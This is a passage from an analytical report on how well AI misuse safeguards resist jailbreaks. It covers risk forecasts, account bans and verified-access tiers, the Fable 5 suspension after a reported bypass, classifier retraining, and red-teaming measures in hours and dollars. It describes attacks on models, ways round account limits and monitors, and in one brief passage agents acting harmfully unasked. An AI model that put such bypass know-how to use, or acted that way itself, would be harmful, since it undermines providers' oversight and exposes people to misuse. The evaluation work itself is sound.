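S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and its logarithm is modelled as a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. About 1/n of prompts score above the worst of n prompts, so the expected score of that worst prompt is −(log n + b) ÷ a. Because the slope a is negative, this score rises with n.

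To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were that close. A simpler method, which extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its top end, underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

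A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers generated many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst request would fail in more than half of tries.

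Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests gets a harmful answer when each is sent once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The calculation uses each request's own failure probability, because it would be a mistake to apply the average to repeated tries at one prompt. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if every request rarely fails. For a million independent requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, it is about 63 percent.

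All these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. The method corrects for the small size of a test but not for differences between the test prompts and an attacker's. Chance can also affect the forecast, because the line depends on only ten prompts. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and a forecast for billions of requests would assume that the line stays straight far beyond that range. Within those limits, a developer can learn far more from this method than from a perfect score on a few hundred prompts.

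### When the provider cuts the tries short

The repeated-tries formula assumes that the attacker can make all k tries. A provider that monitors accounts may stop the attacker sooner. If someone repeatedly tries to get practical help that the policy forbids, OpenAI may block more of the account's requests, remove access to the most sensitive capabilities, or ban the user.

Suppose a provider closes an account after ten refused requests. Against the even system, a user repeating one request then has a 34 percent chance of success per account, compared with 87 percent over 50 tries without the ban, and would need about three accounts on average to get an answer. Against the uneven system, someone who already has a weak prompt succeeds within ten tries 99.4 percent of the time. Limits on tries therefore work best when every prompt rarely succeeds, and do little against an attacker who brings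 a weak prompt that someone else has already found.

They also matter more when a single answer isn't enough, as with a biological weapon. OpenAI therefore worries less about one reply getting past one layer, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to slow an attacker down. If attackers need many answers, a benchmark that counts single harmful answers may overstate how much an attacker gains from each. The assumption that they need many becomes weaker as models improve, since an agent might complete several steps in one session.

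To limit a person's tries, the provider has to know which requests came from that person. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API may have thousands of users behind one account. It can label each user's requests with a safety identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Without the label, one person's 50 tries may be hard to pick out from everyone else's requests.

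### Stricter and looser accounts

Besides stopping an account, a provider can change how the model responds to it. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter limit on cybersecurity help, which rules out most of the dual-use requests the model normally allows. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its monitoring systems take in more context for those users. After an attacker makes a few suspicious requests, the safeguards may therefore be less likely to fail than they were when a tester measured them.

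Verified security professionals get the opposite treatment. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access, Blue for general defensive work and Red for advanced testing and research. In tests that OpenAI published in September, turning on Blue transformed the results for some tasks:

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
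| The same tasks with Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks, standard access | 8% | 7.4% |
| The same tasks with Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% |

Blue made almost no difference on a test of more sensitive tasks, such as getting around login checks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard access and 2.0 percent with Blue. Blue had removed the separate screening of cybersecurity requests, so the remaining refusals presumably came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and made available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent.

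The safeguards that apply depend on the model, the organisation's approvals and a request setting, as well as the user's level of access. OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, as it stood in late November 2026, lists reduced refusals with Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol but standard safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Astra has reduced refusals with Blue only in organisations that also have approval for Red. Approved users have to turn the setting on for the request because it is off by default, so the same person could send the same prompt to the same model twice and be refused only when the setting is off.

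Anthropic has a similar scheme. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
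| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

The engineer who wants exploit code to check a company's servers might qualify for Defense Access if Anthropic treats the work as confirming a flaw, but would need Red Team Access if Anthropic treats it as developing an exploit. Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their security work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level, and warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work by mistake.

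In biology, whether a user has been vetted can determine which model answers. In August, Anthropic was sending ordinary users' dual-use biology requests from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and vetted researchers can now apply. OpenAI also gives vetted organisations more help with dual-use biology, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

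An ordinary benchmark may not reveal differences in safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. Those scores alone give no reason to think that the two treat a request for exploit code differently.

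### Age, apps and APIs

The right answer sometimes depends on the user. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, its models follow stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous challenges, and should refuse romantic role-play. A reply that passes a test for adults may therefore be wrong for a teenager. OpenAI runs separate tests with the teenage protections on, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. Those tests do not measure how often the company gets a user's age wrong, and a teenager it mistakes for an adult would get the adult rules.

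Safeguards can also depend on how a request reaches the model. Fable 5's fallback, for example, is on by default in Anthropic's apps but not in the API. Daybreak's reduced refusals for GPT-6.1 Terra work through OpenAI's newer developer interface, the Responses API, but OpenAI applies standard safeguards to that model in the older one, Chat Completions.

OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned actions, harmful things an agent does without being asked, varies in the same way. If the monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas a task in the API stops. OpenAI does not apply this monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In the Responses API, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot connect them. The monitor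 might stop some harmful agent tasks whoever started them, though it is not primarily a safeguard against misuse. A tester who uses only one interface would not see these differences.

### What one clean account misses

A run from a clean account can simulate a casual misuser fairly realistically, because that person probably has standard access and no history of suspicious requests.

The same run can understate how well a service resists a persistent attacker. It counts each harmful answer but leaves out the review that might follow and the stricter limits that a suspicious account would face. If a provider exempts a tester's account from enforcement, the tester can send thousands of harmful prompts, which an ordinary account might be stopped from doing.

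The run can also make the service look stronger than it is, because it leaves out attackers who gain access to a verified account. Suppose 2 percent of attackers do this, and attackers using Astra to write exploits complete tasks at the rates in OpenAI's September test, which were 92 percent with verified access and 2.4 percent with standard access. The average completion rate across all attackers would be 4.2 percent (0.98 × 2.4 + 0.02 × 92), but a test of standard access would find only 2.4 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and the tasks came from a test of defensive work, so 4.2 percent isn't an estimate of real misuse. But the example explains why providers require stronger login protection from verified users. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to have logins that resist phishing, and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, which a thief could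 keep using.

The rate of false positives measured from one account can also be too high or too low for other users. In a test from a standard account, Astra would seem almost useless for writing exploits, but a defender with the right access could complete most such tasks. A security researcher whose account OpenAI has wrongly rated as higher risk would get more refusals than the test predicts.

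Testers may not have a standard account. The four private companies that tried to jailbreak Astra for OpenAI used a special API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This helps them find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker could, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is stronger evidence than the same result from a standard account. An outside tester without such access may send hundreds of harmful prompts from one account, which looks much like an attack. If the provider tightens its safeguards partway through, the first and last prompts will have tested different systems.

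## Robustness over time

The fifth premise is that a benchmark score becomes less reliable over time as the provider updates its system and attackers learn more about it, though people continue to quote the score. Claude Fable 5 is a good test case because, in the model's first two months, Anthropic released it, suspended it, brought it back with a retrained classifier and then replaced another classifier.

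### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private companies had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. PBS reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with the White House.

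Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the US think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

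On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon report proved

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to help at first, but then helped in response to requests that Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers followed these requests with several manual steps.

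One confirmed case like this proves that the safeguards do not block every request they are meant to block. It does not contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because the technique worked only for a narrow kind of task. It also does not show how reliably the technique works, whether it would work on more dangerous tasks, or whether it gives attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

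The government was concerned about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking ability. The news site Coinlive reports that David Sacks, who leads on AI at the White House, made this argument and added that Anthropic had called Mythos a "cyber weapon" in need of regulation. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

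Officials may also have had other evidence. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a WIRED report that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of the safeguards. Without details, outsiders cannot judge how serious these weaknesses were. According to the same report, the administration wanted Fable 5 kept offline until Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its safeguards. The government seems to have accepted less than that, since it lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

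Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. When it gave other models the tasks in the report, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over one narrow jailbreak, frontier companies could release almost nothing.

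This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. The flaws were simple enough for many models to find, so finding them does not show whether the technique would let someone use Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require trying the technique on difficult, unknown flaws and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe such a test.

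The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, Tom's Hardware reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their view of the old safeguards is important because Amazon had got past them. But Anthropic gave no figures from the assessment, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have gaps.

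Many outside experts thought the order was a mistake, and dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop. One signatory, Moussouris, found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Kahn 2026). CyberScoop also quotes Senator Warner asking whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. CNAS took no position on how serious the jailbreak was, but recommended that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. These steps would resolve most of the questions that a single report leaves open.

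Amazon's researchers found within days what other testers had missed in thousands of hours, but most of the earlier testers had been looking for something else. Anthropic gave them tasks that included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a system, and the most serious failure they could find was a universal jailbreak. One outside tester, ALICE, noticed before the release that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently, although it could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks. This inconsistency was the same general kind of weakness that Amazon's researchers later found, but it did not count as a major failure in the earlier tests.

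### What the retrained classifier fixed

Anthropic responded by training a new version of its cybersecurity classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. A developer typically retrains a classifier by adding the requests it missed to its training data, along with similar but harmless ones, and adjusting its weights until it separates the two. The developer then has to check that the classifier still catches what it caught before.

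The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. But Anthropic says the replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99 percent figure applies only to the technique in the report. An attacker who finds it blocked can look for a variant, and some variants may still work. The testing company Trajectory Labs had done this before the release. It developed a jailbreak that got past an early version of the safeguards and let a model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. After Anthropic changed the safeguards, Trajectory Labs took five days to get the jailbreak working again.

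Developers commonly check a fix with a regression test, which reruns past failures after every change to see whether any have come back. Suppose a system has 200 weaknesses, of which testers have found 50. The developer fixes those 50, and the system gets a perfect score on its regression test. Unless the fixes also close some of the others, 150 weaknesses remain. If retraining creates five more, the total rises to 155 and the score is still perfect.

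Regression tests are still worth running because retraining can undo an earlier fix, and attackers with little skill often rely on jailbreaks that others have published. A perfect score is good evidence that those old jailbreaks no longer work, but little evidence of how the model would hold up against an attacker who can find new ones.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's restrictions before the suspension. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the reported behaviour would make the model worse for defence. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris again objected that strict safeguards were holding defenders back while attackers carried on.

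Anthropic later relaxed its restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic also let all users look for security flaws in source code with the new Fable 5.1. Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get similar help from Fable 5 in June. A benchmark that counted such help as a failure would rate Fable 5.1 as less safe, even though Anthropic made the change on purpose.

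The harm a given answer can do also changes. When Anthropic published its categories of cybersecurity requests in July, it gave the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. Such a jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so it would give an attacker nothing new. A test that still counted this answer as a dangerous failure would overstate the risk.

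### Several systems under one name

The retrained classifier was one of several changes to Fable 5 that summer. Each could make some earlier results out of date:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 11 June | The safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI becomes visible to users | Earlier tests of such tasks may include interventions that the tester could not see |
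| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model | Outside testers cannot repeat their tests |
| 1 July | The model returns with a retrained cybersecurity classifier | June results for coding and security may no longer apply |
| By 7 August | Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology | The same flagged request gets an answer from a different model |
| 7 August | A new biology classifier cuts biology fallbacks by about 85 percent | June results for biology mostly describe the fallback model |

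Anthropic changed the safeguard on AI development days after releasing the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic had used one to release the model quickly with few false positives. It apologised and called this the wrong trade-off.

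The biology restrictions were also temporary. Anthropic says it began with a very broad classifier because developing a precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Someone who tested Fable 5 on biology in June and found it almost useless was right at the time, but the result would have misled a doctor choosing a model in August.

Outside researchers could not repeat June tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards during the suspension, and from 1 July the model had a different classifier. They cannot check the June results unless Anthropic restores the old classifier for testing.

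Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 warns that its results for the Claude app are a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June, because system prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from models. Before the release, for example, Anthropic added instructions to the app's system prompt telling the model not to give specific guidance on using illegal drugs, such as doses and combinations. The company reports that this significantly improved the model's behaviour on its test, with no retraining.

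However, not every change affects every score. A new biology classifier, for example, should make little difference to a test about fraud. Providers can also reuse safeguards on a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so results for those safeguards may remain useful even though the model has changed. To judge whether an old score still applies, a reader needs to know which parts of the system it depended on and whether the provider has changed them.

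### When a test wears out

A test can stop being useful even if the system stays the same. A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. HarmBench is the collection of harmful requests that Kaur compared with real chatbot queries. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists the benchmark as saturated, based on results from 81 models, each tested on 400 prompts.

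These results come from direct requests for each harmful thing. The original HarmBench evaluation combined its prompts with 16 attack methods, which is a much harder test. The direct version is saturated because most models now refuse plainly worded requests from this list, but they might not resist the attacks.

Tests of ability lose their usefulness in the same way. Cybench, a test of hacking skill, no longer captured differences between models, so Anthropic did not run it on Mythos 5. A saturated safety test can still reveal a problem, because if a model that used to refuse all 400 prompts suddenly answers 30 of them, something has gone wrong with its safeguards.

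A benchmark's public prompts can also enter a model's training data, which is called contamination. A developer might train on them deliberately or collect them by accident with other web pages. The model may then refuse those prompts without becoming better at recognising similar requests. Exposure is plausible for HarmBench, because its prompts are public and Anthropic, for example, trains on public web pages. However, outsiders can rarely prove exposure for a particular model.

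Golchin and Wetter found that HarmBench's prompts succeeded far more often without their alarming language. This is consistent with contamination, since a model that had memorised the prompts might behave this way. However, a model that had never seen them might do the same if it had learned to refuse alarming words.

Developers can replace old prompts, but this makes scores harder to compare over time. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote its test prompts about violence to include fewer requests for persuasive writing and more about planning and logistics. Anthropic retested its older models on the updated tests, and warns that their scores may differ from those in earlier system cards. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmless reply to 96.94 percent of harmful requests on these tests, and Opus 4.8 to 97.46 percent. Comparing Fable 5 with the older model's original score would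 mix the effect of the new prompts with any difference between the models.

### Newer can mean stronger

One objection to the fifth premise is that providers usually change their safeguards to improve them. If they succeed, an old score will underestimate the current safeguards, which is a safer mistake than overestimating them.

The best-known figures supporting this objection come from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, but only 11 on Fable 5.

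The suspension interrupted the tests of Fable 5, so Hall calls the 11 successful jailbreaks a minimum. But the interruption is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If Fable 5 were as easy to jailbreak as Opus 4.8 and the successful jailbreaks were spread evenly through the catalogue, 0DIN would have found 11 after testing only about 12 percent of it (11 ÷ 91). Hall says 0DIN runs each new model through the entire catalogue and did its run before Anthropic cut off access.

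Hall also does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot calculate a success rate, and the count does not show how harmful each jailbreak was. 0DIN sells a tool for testing models against known attacks, so it benefits if customers believe that such attacks still work. This makes its praise for Anthropic's progress more credible, but it also gives 0DIN a reason to stress that 11 remain. Hall attributes the suspension to a jailbreak that a hacker had published, not to Amazon's finding. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied that the published one was a real jailbreak.

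The catalogue consists of jailbreaks that people had already discovered, many probably on earlier models, and developers have had time to train against them. A falling count is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic has closed known gaps, but weaker evidence about how its models handle new attacks.

Before the release, one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single-message requests about cyberattacks, and none succeeded. This result is better than 0DIN's, but the two are compatible, because 0DIN may have used different jailbreaks or asked about subjects that Fable 5's strongest classifiers do not cover.

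### A newer model that did worse

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested whether the improvement continued. Franco attacked three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of automated attack, one that sends a single message and one that adapts to the model's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five language models judged the reply harmful.

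| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Single-message attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Cybersecurity requests only, both kinds | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive attack, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

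Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, which agrees with 0DIN's counts. But Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst overall, so the earlier improvement did not predict how the next version would do.

Resistance also improved for some subjects and worsened for others. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent for child safety but rose from 2.9 to 11.3 percent for crime and economic harm. Fable 5.1 remained far more resistant than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, where Anthropic had concentrated much of its work on safeguards.

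Fable 5 did better partly because it gave no reply to 44 percent of the attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive attacks succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Blocking still provides real protection, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed. But a provider may later block fewer requests to reduce false positives, which could make a system that relied on frequent blocking easier to attack.

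The models' ranking also depends on the grading rule. Opus 4.8 ranks below Fable 5.1 if one or two of the five graders are enough to count an attack as successful, while Fable 5 ranks best under every rule. The June version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three graders and reported success rates of 11.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.1 percent for Fable 5 under the strongest attack. With the newer panel and its stricter rule, these rates fell to 8.5 and 5.0 percent.

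The largest source of uncertainty is that Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which could have raised the success rate even if the safeguards were equally strong. Franco argues that a better attacker would have improved both kinds of attack about equally, whereas the single-message attack improved much more. That argument is not conclusive, because a single-message attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes that message. Franco trusts the direction of the change but not its size, and has not repeated the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker.

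If the newer attacker explains much of the increase, Fable 5.1 may be no weaker than Fable 5, but Fable 5's original score would then be out of date for another reason. The newer attacker would probably have got past Fable 5 more often too, even if Anthropic had not changed its safeguards.

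## Evidence that supports stronger claims

Testers can add other kinds of evidence to a benchmark run, but a developer first has to decide what it wants to prove. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. For a provider that wants to keep intruders from using its model to write exploit code, they would work like this:

1. State the requirement. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks is a rule for customers. The developer turns it into a requirement for the safeguards, which must prevent customers from using the model to carry out cyberattacks. It also says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
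2. Describe the safeguards. These include measures that keep attackers off the service, measures that stop anyone on the service from getting harmful help, and maintenance that keeps both working as attacks change.
3. Collect evidence. This can come from red-teaming, automated attacks or a fixed set of prompts. Outside organisations should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
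4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes down its reasons, shows them to outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

A benchmark run is one piece of evidence in this process. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers. But AISI lets developers set the requirement and make the final decision, so the process is only as demanding as the requirement they choose. For example, a developer could easily show that its safeguards stop a beginner who gives up after an hour.

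### Forecasts from real conversations

To test how a model responds to ordinary users, a developer can use real prompts instead of invented ones. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation, and software then labelled any replies that broke the rules.

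This gave OpenAI a forecast for each kind of harm, such as about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. OpenAI predicted about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5, but expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

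A forecast like this is much better evidence about casual misusers than a list of prompts researchers made up. It is weak evidence about persistent attackers, because each conversation ends after one new reply, so nobody can respond to a refusal. It also leaves out people who would start misusing the service only because the new model can do more.

### Measuring expert effort

To learn about determined attackers, testers need people who attack the system and keep changing their approach. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A test that every system fails cannot distinguish good safeguards from bad ones, so AISI also measures how long an expert needs to find such a jailbreak:

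| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

AISI's widely quoted 40-fold increase comes from the first comparison (420 minutes ÷ 10 is 42). The expert broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but needed a new and complex attack for the newer one. That is a real improvement, but the exact ratio means little. If the expert had needed 20 minutes to break the older model, the increase would have been about 20-fold. The comparison also covers only two leading systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it isn't an estimate of progress across the industry.

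Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. In a public contest to attack AI agents, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the differences in how well they resisted the attacks. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Expert time is also weak evidence of how much harm a jailbreak could do. AISI measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, and warns that compliance doesn't establish whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

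### Finding, fixing and checking

In 2026 AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in agent tasks with several turns. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that it then updated the safeguards several times, but does not describe the updates. AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

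OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that other outside red-teamers had found and verified. That is good evidence that those attacks no longer worked, but it does not replace the missing check by AISI, which had found a different attack. When GPT-5.5 came out, readers knew that someone had recently broken its safeguards in six hours, and they had only OpenAI's word that it had improved them.

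AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made changes after each. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

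OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10 percent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

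A single chip would need about 80 years to do that much computing, yet a few people kept finding universal jailbreaks in hours. Machine hours and expert hours therefore measure different things, and having many of one cannot make up for having few of the other.

### Effort in dollars

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into components, built a program to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack with the same program.

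Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every subject tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked for cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI priced a search by one program using popular techniques, so its $14,000 figure doesn't contradict AISI's results for GPT-5.6, even though ten hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour (an invented rate) would cost only $2,000. AISI's experts could invent techniques, and OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policy and let them read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. They also tested versions from before OpenAI's last repairs. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks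 about tenfold for some models, and it calls its leaderboard a floor.

The dollar figures are most useful for identifying weak safeguards. A system that a program can break for $58 offers little protection against anyone. If breaking it that way costs more than $14,000, the specialist may still find a cheaper method.

### What 1,700 hours without a find would prove

Suppose red-teamers spend 1,700 hours on a system and find no universal jailbreak, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's final classifier design. If finds came at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in that time would be:

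P(none) = e^(−1700λ)

This chance is 5 percent when λ is about 3.0 ÷ 1,700, so the rate is below about one find per 570 hours with 95 percent confidence. This is the rule of three again, applied to hours instead of prompts.

Even if the assumption held, 100 attackers who each spent 5.7 hours would still, at the upper limit, find an average of one universal jailbreak between them, and one may be enough if they share it. But the assumption fails for at least three reasons.

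**Skill.** Suppose specialists contributed only 170 of the 1,700 hours, and the other participants had no realistic chance of success. The test then contains only 170 useful hours, and the upper limit on specialists' success rate rises to one find per 57 hours.

An hour of testing is stronger evidence if the testers have access to live feedback from the classifiers, as GPT-5.6's testers did, and weaker evidence if the rules forbid automated attacks.

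**Learning.** Attackers build on what they have already tried. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to develop, one team working for 1,700 hours would probably find it, but 170 people working separately for ten hours each would not. In Anthropic's week-long public contest in 2025, all four successes came after the fifth day. If the success rate were constant and effort were equal each day, the chance of that would be about 0.7 percent ((2/7)⁴).

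Total hours are therefore a poor summary of a red-teaming exercise. The longest time that any one skilled person or team spent may be more informative, because a patient attacker would also keep working for a long time.

### How serious a jailbreak is

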